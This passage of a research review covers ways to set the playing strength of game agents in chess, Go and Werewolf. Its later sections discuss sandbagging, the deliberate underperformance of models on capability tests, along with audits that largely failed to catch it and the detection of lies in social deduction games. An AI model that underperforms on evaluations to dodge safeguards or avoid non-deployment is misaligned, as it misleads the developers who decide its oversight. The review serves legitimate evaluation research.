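A designer could also make a weaker agent that plays as well as it can by using a less capable language model or a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

Limiting the training data has a similar effect. Frisoni and colleagues used three small chess models trained only on games by players rated below 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. They then trained copies of each to imitate grandmasters. Copies of the models with higher limits played slightly better, but copies of a fourth model, trained with no rating limit, were much stronger. Such models give the designer a few fixed levels, with no easy way to set a strength between them.

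In Werewolf, a designer could use a checkpoint from earlier in an agent's training as a weaker opponent. The werewolves trained by latent-space policy optimization, for example, became much stronger between the first training round and the third. Each checkpoint needs its own test games because later ones aren't always stronger, as Zhang and colleagues found when they rewarded a Werewolf agent only for winning.

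Using a weaker model lowers the quality of an agent's speech, which Stockfish's method and DVM's target do not. But the designer cannot choose which mistakes the model makes. Early werewolves in latent-space policy optimization sometimes revealed their own role, which does not help someone learn to spot a subtle lie. Some models cannot cope with the game at all. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* originally included Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B but had to drop both for this reason.

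### Asking for a level or a strategy

The easiest way to adjust a language model's strength is to tell it in the prompt how to play. DVM's prompted baselines hardly responded to a target win rate, but a prompt can specify other targets, such as an Elo rating or a style of play.

*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents LLAMIA, a language model connected to the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In one task, LLAMIA receives a position and an Elo rating in words, and has to choose the move that a human with that rating played. The versions below all use a language model of the same size.

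| Version | Moves that match the human's |
|---|---|
| Trained without an engine | 34% |
| Untrained, with the engine's advice as text | 39% |
| Trained, with the engine's advice as text | 45% |
| Trained, with the engine's internal state as well (LLAMIA) | 53% |

The rating in the prompt changes which parts of the position LLAMIA attends to. In a position with a forced checkmate, its attention concentrates on the squares and pieces involved in the mate when it is told to play at 2000, but spreads over the pieces in general when it is told to play at 1100. When twelve skilled players tried to tell whether they were facing a person or a program, they identified LLAMIA as a program in 39% of trials, compared with 72% for the trained version that received only text.

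A model can learn to follow a rating stated in words, but most of the benefit came from training and access to the engine. The tests also measure how closely LLAMIA's moves resemble human moves, so they do not show how often it wins at each requested rating. Werewolf has no measured standard for an instruction such as "play like a beginner", so a designer would have to test what win rate each instruction produces.

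*Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* tests instructions about style instead. A "support" prompt tells the agent to agree with likely allies and defend them, and an "attack" prompt tells it to cast doubt on likely opponents. The full agent also estimates everyone's role and switches between the two prompts as the game develops. With GPT-4o-mini, the full agent raised the werewolves' win rate from 40% to 60%. The village won 73% of games with the full agent, 80% with switching but no role estimates, and 45% with role estimates but no switching.

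These differences are too uncertain to use as settings. With 30 games each, the werewolves' 20-point gain could be due to chance, and 45% is not a possible result in 30 games. More usefully, the prompts directly changed what the agents said. A supportive seer praised another player's call for cooperation, and an attacking werewolf planned to discredit a rival's claim. Prompting can therefore adjust the agents' speech, which DVM does not change.

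The effect of a strategy also depends on the opponent. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026), a small language model selected tactics every five seconds for a squad of five trained fighters. The squad's win rate rose from 11% to 24% against an opponent that changed its own tactics, but the advice did harm against an aggressive opponent. The model selected surrounding the enemy 83.8% of the time, whoever the enemy was.

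### Learning levels from human games

Skill conditioning gives a model a skill level as an input, so that one set of weights can play at many levels. The best-developed example is the chess model in *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), which was trained on 169 million online games to predict the moves people made, including the bad ones.

Maia-2 receives the position, the rating of the player to move and the opponent's rating. It sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, as Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, describe. Each category has its own list of learned numbers. The network combines these lists with its description of the board at a stage that determines which features of the position influence the move. The same threat to a queen can therefore count for a lot at 2000 and very little at 1100. (How much Maia-2 still knows at its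 weak settings is a separate matter.)

The original Maia used nine separate models, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. The results were erratic, since one model might miss the correct move in a position where the models just above and below it found it. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 1% of positions for the original Maia and 27% for Maia-2. Maia-2 also predicted human moves slightly better, at 53.3% against 51.4% for the best older model. Perfect prediction is impossible because the same person may choose different moves in the same position.

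Changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's choice of move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%. The opponent's level would probably matter more in Werewolf, because players have to adapt their lies to the people they are trying to deceive.

A program can match human moves without matching human results. If it always plays the move most common among 1100-rated players, it avoids the unusual blunders that individual players make, so it may win more often than they do. Choosing moves at random according to the predicted probabilities would bring some of those blunders back.

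Chen and colleagues combine human data with search, and they do measure win rates. They trained a network on 495,000 Go games to give every move a strength score, so that moves by higher-ranked players score higher on average. During the search, the program favours moves whose scores are close to those of the chosen rank. These are the results for some of its settings against the 5-dan setting:

| Setting | Win rate |
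|---|---|
| 9 dan (strongest) | 73.6% |
| 7 dan | 62.4% |
| 5 dan | 50% (by definition) |
| 3 dan | 43.2% |
| 1 dan | 20.8% |
| 3–5 kyu (weakest) | 4.0% |

The win rate fell at every step across all eleven settings, though some steps were tiny. The program also chose the human's move 51% of the time, compared with 43% for the method that uses z. However, its opponent was another version of itself, so we still don't know whether its 3-dan setting wins half its games against 3-dan people.

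An earlier version recognised the ranks of human players well but won at most 6% of games at any setting. The search kept including moves that people almost never play, which the network had not learned to score. Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding random moves to the training data as an extra, lowest rank. Any Werewolf agent that scores speeches by comparing them with human ones could have the same problem, because language models produce speeches that no human player would.

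Skill conditioning would suit Werewolf well, since a model could learn how beginners talk as well as how they vote, but suitable data is scarce. Maia-2 learned from roughly 9,000 times as many games as FanLang-9 contains. Each player would also need a skill rating, which is hard to calculate when each result depends on nine people. Chen and colleagues suggest that saved training checkpoints could generate games at different levels where human records are lacking. This would provide enough games, but an agent trained on them would learn to play like a half-trained program.

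### Playing for a close game

Chess and Go programs can also change their objective. At each turn, the *Minibal* algorithm picks the move that should win by the smallest margin. If it expects every move to lose, it picks the one with the smallest loss. It still assumes that the opponent will play to win.

In tests, the algorithm played 800 matches in each of seven board games, including chess. It used strong evaluation networks against an opponent with weak ones.

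| Goal of the search | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest margin | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| The smallest winning margin | 21% | 54% | 24% |
| The margin closest to zero | 1% | 30% | 69% |

The last row is a simpler version that ignores which side is ahead. It probably lost so often because it kept choosing slightly worse positions, which even a weak opponent could turn into a win. The successful version had trouble with extremely weak opponents, against whom it averaged 38 on a scale where 0 is an even result and 100 means winning every game.

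Fujita (2022), in *AlphaDDA*, uses a strong program's estimate of who is winning to change its strength during the game. As *Minibal* explains, the most successful of three versions varies the amount of search:

number of simulations = 10^(A × (v + B)), up to a fixed maximum

Here v is the average of the program's recent estimates of its own position, and A and B are constants. To use invented values, if A were −2 and v rose from 0 to 0.5, the program would search a tenth as much. Setting the constants requires many test games against opponents of about the right level. The other two versions disable random parts of the network or make the search prefer worse moves.

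Neither method transfers easily to games with hidden roles. Werewolf has no draws and no score to calculate a margin from. An agent could try to keep its estimated chance of winning near a target, such as 50% or a lower 40%, but the estimate depends on knowing who is on which side. Only the werewolves know that, and a villager who wrongly believes the village is ahead would ease off just when the village needs help. The method would therefore work better for werewolves, but it would still need a way to make their speeches more or less convincing.

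### Changing the rules

A designer can change the game's rules and leave the players as they are. Game Arena's rule changes lowered the village's win rate by almost 17 percentage points with the same model in every seat. *RuleSmith* (2026) automates the search for such changes in CivMini, a small strategy game in which an Empire and a group of Nomads have different units. The search can vary twelve numbers in the rules, such as a soldier's strength or the cost of a new unit.

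Two language models play a batch of games under each proposed set of rules. The program then calculates how far the results are from balanced:

loss = |Empire's win rate − 0.5| + |Nomads' win rate − 0.5| + 0.5 × share of draws

Bayesian optimization, a search method for problems where each test takes a lot of time or computation, uses the results so far to predict which rules to try next. It tests promising rules in up to 64 games and others in as few as 16. A full search takes about 3,500 games. The Empire won 11.3% of games under the default rules and 47.6% of 500 games under the optimized rules (95% interval 43% to 52%). Replacing the two 0.5 targets with 0.4 and 0.6 would make the search aim for a 40% win rate instead.

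The balance can disappear when the players change. These are the Empire's win rates with larger (8-billion-parameter) and smaller (2-billion-parameter) versions of one model, over 100 games each:

| Rules tuned for | Large against large | Small Empire against large Nomads |
|---|---|---|
| Large against large | 51% | 24% |
| Large Empire against small Nomads | 29% | 6% |

Switching to a different model of similar strength on both sides did little harm to the balance between them. Three people also played 120 games against the models and won most of them, but the Empire and the Nomads still did about equally well. The rules can therefore balance the two sides but cannot make up for a large difference in skill between the players.

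Unlike Werewolf, CivMini has no hidden information. Werewolf also has fewer numbers to adjust, and changing some of them, such as the number of werewolves, has a large effect. Rule changes would suit a designer who wants evenly matched teams of full-strength players. They are little use for making one werewolf an easier opponent, because they apply to everyone and don't change how well the werewolf lies.

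### Adjusting after every game

All these methods need the right setting for a particular opponent. Adaptive difficulty finds it with a feedback loop, in which the program measures the results, compares them with the target and adjusts the agent.

A simple loop works as follows. Suppose the designer can set the agent's Elo rating and wants it to win 40% of games. After each game,

new rating = old rating + K × (0.4 − result)

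where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is the step size. If K is 10, the agent's rating falls by 6 points after a win and rises by 4 after a loss. These changes cancel out on average when the agent wins exactly 40% of its games, so the loop needs no estimate of the opponent's skill.

It does need a lot of games. If the agent starts 200 points too strong, it initially wins about 68% of games. Each result is then only weak evidence, because an agent at the right level would also win quite often. The designer has to choose between a fast loop and a steady one:

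| K | Games to remove three quarters of the 200-point error | Typical error in the win rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 100 | 4 points |
| 40 | About 25 | 8 points |

The games in FanLang-9 lasted about 22 minutes on average, so 25 games would take more than nine hours and 100 games about 37. By then a beginner might have improved, and the loop would be relying on results that no longer reflected the player's skill. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment that adjusted z after each game of Go and needed about 20 games to settle. Werewolf would probably take longer, because one agent is only partly responsible for its team's result. If the other players change from game to game, the loop may adjust the agent to suit whoever played in the earlier games.

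Estimating a player's strength is much faster when moves are considered as well as results. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) estimates a Go player's rank from how likely players at various levels are to make the same moves, Chen and colleagues' strength score, and the size of the player's mistakes. The estimate was exactly right 37.5% of the time after one game and 79.6% after ten. After one game, it was within one rank 82.8% of the time. Guessing among the 11 possible ranks would be exactly right about 9% of the time.

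A Werewolf player makes only a few votes and night actions in a game, compared with around a hundred moves for a Go player, so most of the evidence about their skill is in what they say. An adaptive agent would need to judge, for example, whether a learner noticed a contradiction in its story. It could then tell a better or worse lie in the next game without waiting for dozens of results.

### How the methods compare

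The Werewolf ratings in this table are partly inferred from chess and Go, because nobody has tested most of these methods in a game with hidden roles.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Human likeness | Control over speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing two agents | Exact on average if opponents don't adapt | Low, once both agents exist | That of the two agents, with nothing in between | Switches between two ways of speaking |
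| Deliberate mistakes | Good after testing, though levels may be uneven | Low | Poor | None, unless the agent plans its speeches |
| Weaker models or checkpoints | A few fixed levels | Low if the models exist, but each needs testing | Varies, with some very unnatural errors | Speech gets worse in ways the designer can't choose |
| Prompting | Unreliable for win rates | Very low without extra training | Good in chess after training | Direct, but with unpredictable effects on winning |
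| Learning from human games | Good for human moves, less certain for win rates | High, because it needs many rated games | Best | Good if the data include speeches |
| Playing for a close game | Near 50% in board games, worse against very weak opponents | Needs a strong player that can judge positions | Untested with people | None |
| Changing the rules | Within a few points for the players used in tuning | Thousands of games | Unchanged | None |
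| Adjusting after every game | Typically 4 to 8 points off once settled | Dozens of games per opponent | Depends on the method it adjusts | Depends on the method it adjusts |

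## What a weakened agent can still do

Suppose an agent could win 65% of its games as a werewolf, but its designer has set it to win 40%. A tester who doesn't know about the setting will measure a win rate of about 40% and may wrongly conclude that the agent is a mediocre liar. The result shows only that the agent can win at least that often against those opponents. More games won't help the tester find the agent's maximum win rate, because they only narrow the margin of error around 40%.

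The same problem affects tests of dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers use the results to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. If a model scores below its ability, it may get fewer safeguards than it needs. High scores are more reliable, since an agent that can win only 40% of its games is very unlikely to win 65% of several hundred.

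### Weak by design or by choice

DVM's agents underperform because Zhang and colleagues trained them to aim for a target win rate. Anyone who has the agent can raise the target to 100% and see how well it plays. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, and the worrying case is a model that does this without being asked. DVM provides no evidence of that, because its Decider can't distinguish a test from an ordinary game and has no incentive to hide its ability.

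Many sandbagging experiments are closer to DVM than their name suggests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses the paper that introduced the term to AI research. In that paper, a model was told to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and its accuracy fell. Summerfield and colleagues object that this result could simply reflect models following instructions. The control condition can't rule that out, because the model was instructed to answer correctly and did so.

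The objection is part of a wider critique of research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want. Summerfield and colleagues compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, convinced many people that the apes had learned it. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has similar weaknesses, in that it often relies on anecdotes and lacks proper controls, has no agreed theory of what would count as evidence, and uses words like "pretending" when nobody has shown an intention to pretend.

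One experiment comes closer to showing a model choosing to underperform. The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it did without this information, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning. But the researchers had put both the goal and the reason to fail into the prompt. The result shows that a model can work out that it should underperform, but it is much weaker evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary use.

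A Werewolf version could use three sets of games with the same model and opponents. The prompt would mention a consequence of winning too often in the first set, include an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the second, and include neither in the third. None of the prompts would ask for weak play. By the earlier formula, distinguishing a 50% win rate from a 60% one would take about 390 games per set.

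The critique limits what these experiments can show about models' inclinations. A low score is still weak evidence about ability, whether the model followed an instruction, pursued a goal or had a target built in.

### What Maia-2 knows at its weakest setting

An agent that plays worse at a lower skill setting may have lost knowledge, or it may have kept the knowledge and stopped acting on it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao and colleagues tested which happens in Maia-2, a chess model that predicts human moves at 11 rating levels. Chess suits this question because a program can determine from the board whether a concept applies, such as a knight being in danger. The study used 172 such concepts, 128 of which concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The rest include forks, pins and threats to the queen.

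The study selected positions where the skill setting made a clear difference. Maia-2 had to blunder at the lowest setting, with a blunder defined as giving up more than 10 percentage points of winning probability. As the rating rose, it had to switch to the best move and keep choosing it. About 1.15 million positions qualified.

Jiao and colleagues tested what information Maia-2 retained at lower skill settings by training probes, small classifiers that read a fact out of a model's internal activity, such as whether an opponent's knight is attacking two pieces at once. Half of the test positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes averaged about 96%, and for a typical concept their accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between skill settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so Maia-2 represents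 these facts in nearly the same form whether it is imitating a novice or an expert.

A probe shows that information is present, but the model might be unable to use it. Jiao and colleagues therefore tried to recover better moves from the weak settings. They retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which turns the internal activity into a choice of move and contains 8% of the model's parameters. They trained it to choose the best move, separately for each of the 71 concepts that had enough positions. In another experiment, they amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, without any retraining. The table gives the share of test positions in which Maia-2 found the best move.

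| Skill setting | Unchanged | Features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features raised the lowest band only to 16.3%, so the choice of features mattered. Jiao and colleagues also tested whether retraining worked by teaching the output layer new ways to choose moves at the weak settings. They trained the layer using only Maia-2's internal activity at the highest setting, and it still found 80.0% of the best moves in the lowest band.

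This is good evidence that a model can play weakly without losing knowledge, but the rise from 14.4% to 82.8% overstates the recovery. The starting figure is low partly because the selection rule excluded every position that Maia-2 solved at its lowest setting. Each retrained layer also specialised in one concept, and on positions about other concepts it did worse, on average, than the original layer at all but the lowest settings. Playing a whole game this way would require knowing before each move which concept mattered.

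The concepts also describe only the current board. Weaker players may differ from stronger ones mostly in how far ahead they plan, and the probes did not test that. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way, or that Maia-2 deliberately conceals anything.

In related work, *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) weakened a small language model by training it to imitate an even smaller one, and added a dial for how strongly this training applied. On multiple-choice questions, the dial brought the model to within about 2 percentage points of a requested score. When its overall score matched the smaller model's, it still solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, compared with 15% for the smaller model. They trained each version only once, so the exact figures may not be reproducible, but the wide gap suggests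 that a weakened model can do hard things that a naturally weak model with the same score cannot.

### Testing DVM's knowledge apart from its choices

DVM would be easier to test than Maia-2 because its Predictor never receives the target win rate. If the same trained Predictor is used for every target, an agent aiming to win 20% of its games and one aiming to win 100% will make the same guesses about the same conversation.

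Zhang and colleagues tested the Predictor by itself on speeches and votes sampled from 600 games. When it named three suspects, at least one was a werewolf in 90.8% of cases, at least two were in 46.2%, and all three were in 9.0%. Adding these figures gives an average of 1.46 werewolves among the three suspects, or 49%. Random guessing scored 32% in the same test. The Predictor's accuracy is modest but well above chance, and the agent has its predictions at every target.

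Zhang and colleagues did not compare these guesses with the Decider's votes at different targets. An experimenter could give both components the same few hundred transcripts, run the Decider at targets from 20% to 100%, and count how often it votes for someone the Predictor labels innocent. If that happens more often at low targets, the agent is not using the Predictor's guesses when it votes. If it happens equally often at every target, the lower win rate must come from other decisions, such as whom the witch poisons. The transcripts have to be the same because an agent that plays badly also changes what the other players say, which could make the werewolves easier or harder to identify.

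Werewolves already know who their partners are, so a tester would look at their speech instead. Since DVM's target win rate barely affects speech, a werewolf set to win 40% of its games may be more persuasive than a tester would expect from that rate.

### Voting worse than chance

Most agents don't have separate parts for guessing and deciding, and a tester may only have their answers or votes to examine. For such cases, *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a method from clinical psychology that helps identify people who are faking memory loss or other impairments. The patient answers a series of two-option questions. Someone who really can't remember will get about half of them right by guessing, so a patient who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

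Similarly, a villager in Werewolf can vote for a werewolf by chance. On the first day of a nine-player game with three werewolves, if the witch has saved the night's victim, everyone is still alive and a villager can vote for any of eight other players. A random vote therefore hits a werewolf 3/8 of the time, or 37.5%. Any rule that ignores the conversation, such as always voting for the player in the next seat, has the same average if the program deals the roles at random.

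Suppose a tester collects one such vote from each of 100 games, and only 20 of them hit a werewolf. The expected number is 37.5, with a standard error of

√(100 × 0.375 × 0.625) = 4.84

The result is 17.5 hits, or 3.6 standard errors, below the number expected from random voting. A villager who voted at random would do this badly only about once in 8,000 attempts.

The baseline changes as players leave. In the invented game, player 6 died before the first vote, so a villager voting at random had seven possible targets and a 43% chance of choosing a werewolf. A test that combines votes from different days needs a separate baseline for each day.

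Scoring above chance on the test is little evidence that an agent is playing as well as it can. Human villagers in FanLang-9 voted for a werewolf about half the time. An agent that could match them but deliberately lowered its rate to 40% would still score above chance.

### An honest villager can do just as badly

In Werewolf, unlike in an exam, three players argue for the wrong answer. If werewolves fool a villager in half of all games, as player 8 fooled players 1 and 9 in the invented game, and the villager votes at random in the other half, only about 19% of the villager's votes will hit a werewolf. That is as bad as the 20 hits in 100 above, even though the villager was trying to win.

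A below-chance result shows that someone's knowledge of the roles influenced the votes. In Werewolf that knowledge may be the werewolves', whereas a below-chance exam score can only reflect the knowledge of whoever is answering.

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which honest players did far worse than they would have by guessing. The game has six players and one werewolf, and each villager holds a clue that helps to identify the werewolf when combined with the others. When the program showed villagers mainly the werewolf's confident false accusation, the group convicted the wrong player in every game. When the werewolf did not try to shift the blame, the group was right 71% of the time with the same limits on what villagers could read. The researchers deliberately put the werewolf in the most influential position, so the experiment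 doesn't show how often this would happen in a normal game.

Ordinary games also give villagers little evidence. In the 100 games of *WOLF* (2025), players' average suspicion of werewolves was 53%, only slightly higher than the 48% to 50% for villagers. Seers and doctors also attracted suspicion, because they often held back what they knew. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. When honest players can barely tell the two sides apart, a liar doesn't have to be very good to make their votes less accurate than chance.

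A better baseline is how honest players vote after hearing the same speeches. Ye and colleagues collected this kind of data from 51 games they had set aside from their training data, measuring how often the village's players, both humans and models, voted for werewolves across 484 votes. An agent that votes for werewolves 20% of the time has probably been fooled like everyone else if honest players do so 22% of the time after the same conversations, but its low rate needs another explanation if they do so 50% of the time.

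Gullibility could still be the explanation, since some models are easier to fool than others. A tester could check this with DVM, because a villager has not been fooled if its Predictor has correctly identified a werewolf but its Decider votes for someone else.

### Models told to do badly

Persuasive liars are not a problem in exams, but the test has had mixed results even there. Cacioli told three small models to underperform deliberately on questions with ten possible answers, where guessing would score 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, which is still above chance.

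Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it, and its economics score fell from 49% to 30%, but it seems to have done this by favouring the fifth and sixth options regardless of their content. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) then reordered the options in 2,000 questions. Llama's answers to individual questions often changed, and the planned question-by-question test was inconclusive, but overall Llama still chose the fifth option about half the time. It scored 72% when the correct answer was fifth and 4% when it was first, so its low score didn't come from recognising the correct answers and avoiding them.

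The instruction may partly explain why no score fell below chance. It told the models to perform like "a much weaker model", which would score about 10%, not less. Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when clearly told to. When Cacioli instead asked for the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%.

More capable models have since scored far below chance when asked for low scores. Gan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four-option questions, on which both normally score about 97%. Claude scored 1.2% when asked for 20% of its ability, and Gemini scored 1.2% when asked for 30%. Guessing would score about 25%, so both models must have identified correct answers and avoided them. Gan and colleagues had asked for low scores, so this isn't evidence that the models sandbag by choice.

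The models also missed the requested levels badly. Claude scored 98% when asked for 60% of its ability and 22% when asked for 40%. DVM's prompted baselines were old models, but these results suggest that prompting a current model wouldn't reliably produce a target win rate either.

### What auditors could and couldn't detect

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the most realistic test so far of whether underperformance can be detected. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were.

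The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right. Across both attempts they got three out of ten right, while random guessing would average five. Taylor and colleagues found probes more promising than methods that used only the models' answers, but probes also raised false alarms.

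Restoring a model's full ability was much easier than telling whether it had been underperforming. Training on a single correct answer from the test in question fully restored both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. This may not matter much for a safety decision, because the tester mainly needs to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution, but warn that it may work less well on a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning, since people had trained the models in their experiment to underperform.

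Their tests had clear correct answers, which most decisions in Werewolf lack. A tester could train a villager agent using votes against real werewolves as the correct examples, but for a werewolf agent the best available substitute might be speeches by skilled human players. If training on a few examples raised an agent's win rate from 40% to 60%, its original score would have understated its ability, whatever the reason. About 95 games before training and 95 after would usually be enough to detect a change that large.

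## Testing lie detection against deceivers of different skill

Researchers could use an agent of adjustable strength to measure how quickly a lie detector's catch rate falls as the liar improves. Nobody appears to have done this yet, but several studies have compared different models as liars, and their results help show what the experiment would need.

### The experiment

In Werewolf, the experiment could go as follows:

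1. Choose a detector and freeze it. It could be a language model that reads transcripts or a probe that reads the speaker's internal activity.
2. Run the detector on speeches by honest players, and set its alarm threshold so that it wrongly flags a fixed share of them, such as 2%.
3. Have one agent play a werewolf at five strengths, under the same rules and against the same opponents.
4. At each strength, record the share of the werewolf's lies that the detector flags. The program knows every role and night action, so it can identify many lies automatically, such as a false claim to be the seer.
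5. Plot this catch rate against the werewolf's strength.
6. Swap the roles by keeping the werewolf at one strength and varying the detector.

In a hypothetical example, detector A catches 80% of the weakest werewolf's lies and 70% of the strongest one's, while detector B catches 95% and 40% respectively. A test on weak liars alone would favour B, but A is the better choice for anyone who expects liars to improve.

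Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 50% one takes about 390 lies at each strength, by the earlier formula for comparing two agents. It takes more if several lies come from the same game, because those lies are not independent.

### Why the roles need swapping

A liar's success depends on the listener as well as the lie. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, measure the two separately in Mini-Mafia, a game with four players. The mafioso kills one villager during the night, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The next day the mafioso and the detective accuse each other, and the remaining villager has the deciding vote. The mafioso's chance of winning, p, follows the formula

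ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. The table gives the villager's chance of voting correctly for two invented values of v.

| m − d | Unresponsive villager (v = 0.5) | Responsive villager (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (the detective is better) | 62% | 88% |
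| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 (the mafioso is better) | 38% | 12% |

If the formula is right, the villager who does best against weak liars does worst against strong ones, because this villager follows whoever argues better. Testing against liars of only one skill level would not reveal this.

Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to 14,000 games among ten models. For combinations of models they had left out of the fit, its error was 77% lower than that of always predicting 50%. However, its predictions were least accurate where the mafioso was most likely to win, so the bottom row of the table is the least certain.

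The models also differed greatly in how well they detected lies. Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 51%, which is close to chance. With Sonnet as the detector, the catch rate would hardly change as the liar improved, but only because it would already be so low.

### What has to stay the same

The rate of false alarms matters most. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest statement. A detector with a high AUROC can still catch few lies when false alarms are kept rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 57% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when it allowed 1%. If the false-alarm rate fell by one point between two deceiver strengths, the catch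 rate could therefore fall sharply even if the lies were no better.

Setting the threshold accurately requires many honest speeches. If a detector raises 10 false alarms in 1,000 honest speeches, its true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 false alarms in 10,000 speeches, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses one fixed threshold to compare all its models, including those trained with a different threshold. Its main measure is the share of all responses that are deceptive and escape the detector. This share falls if the detector improves or the model lies less. An agent may lie less often at some skill levels than at others, so the graded experiment should measure only the share of lies caught.

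The amount of text and the stage of the game also need to match. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents with 28 games between people. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to a given day and named two players as mafia. The table shows how often at least one of the two guesses was right.

| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
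| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All days | 52% | 59% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people do, but the evidence is weak. The overall gap is about 6 points. The margin of error would be about 14 points even if every transcript came from a different game, and most games appear in the table three or four times. The models' messages also averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for the people's, so the detector may have been responding to style rather than to the quality of the lies.

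The rise from day to day is much larger than the gap between models and people. This could distort a graded experiment, because strong werewolves survive longer and leave more evidence, which might make their games look easier to solve than those of weak werewolves. Comparing only first-day speeches would avoid this problem.

Speaking order and players' names can also affect results. In Mini-Mafia, detectives did 7 points better when they spoke last, and players called Bob did 2 points better than players called Diana. Randomising names and speaking order at every strength would control for both.

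An agent with adjustable skill is especially useful for testing probes. Researchers train a probe on one model's internal activity, so they usually need a new probe for each model they compare. If one model can lie at several skill levels without a change to its weights, they can use the same probe at every level.

### What comparisons between models have found

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different general ability play Mafia against one another. They gave each model separate Elo ratings as mafia and as villager. Both ratings rose roughly in line with general ability, but the villager rating rose faster, so villagers should win more often if both sides improve together. All these games had one mafia member and five villagers, and Engels and colleagues warn that other line-ups could give different results.

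A detector may still do worse against better liars. In the graded experiment, the liar improves while the detector stays the same. If the villagers and the liar start out evenly matched, a 100-point gain in the liar's rating would cut the villagers' win rate from 50% to 36%.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games of *Among Us* with 18 models, each game with five crewmates and two impostors. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 had much higher ratings as impostors than the other models, but were no better as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI is improving deception more than detection.

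The disagreement may come from differences between the games. Mafia players can only talk and vote, so villagers can win only by finding the liar. In Among Us, crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, and impostors can win by killing efficiently or lasting until time runs out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call their two ratings Deception Elo and Detection Elo, but both depend only on who won.

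The full-game tests by Zhang and colleagues come closer to the graded experiment, because one trained village faced nine different models as werewolves. The village's guesses about who the werewolves were had an F1 score of 0.64 against Qwen3-4B and 0.52 against Kimi-K2.5. It voted out 91% of the Qwen3-4B werewolves and 62% of the Kimi-K2.5 werewolves. But the village also scored 0.64 against Qwen3.7-Max, which a ranking by general ability would have placed far above Qwen3-4B.

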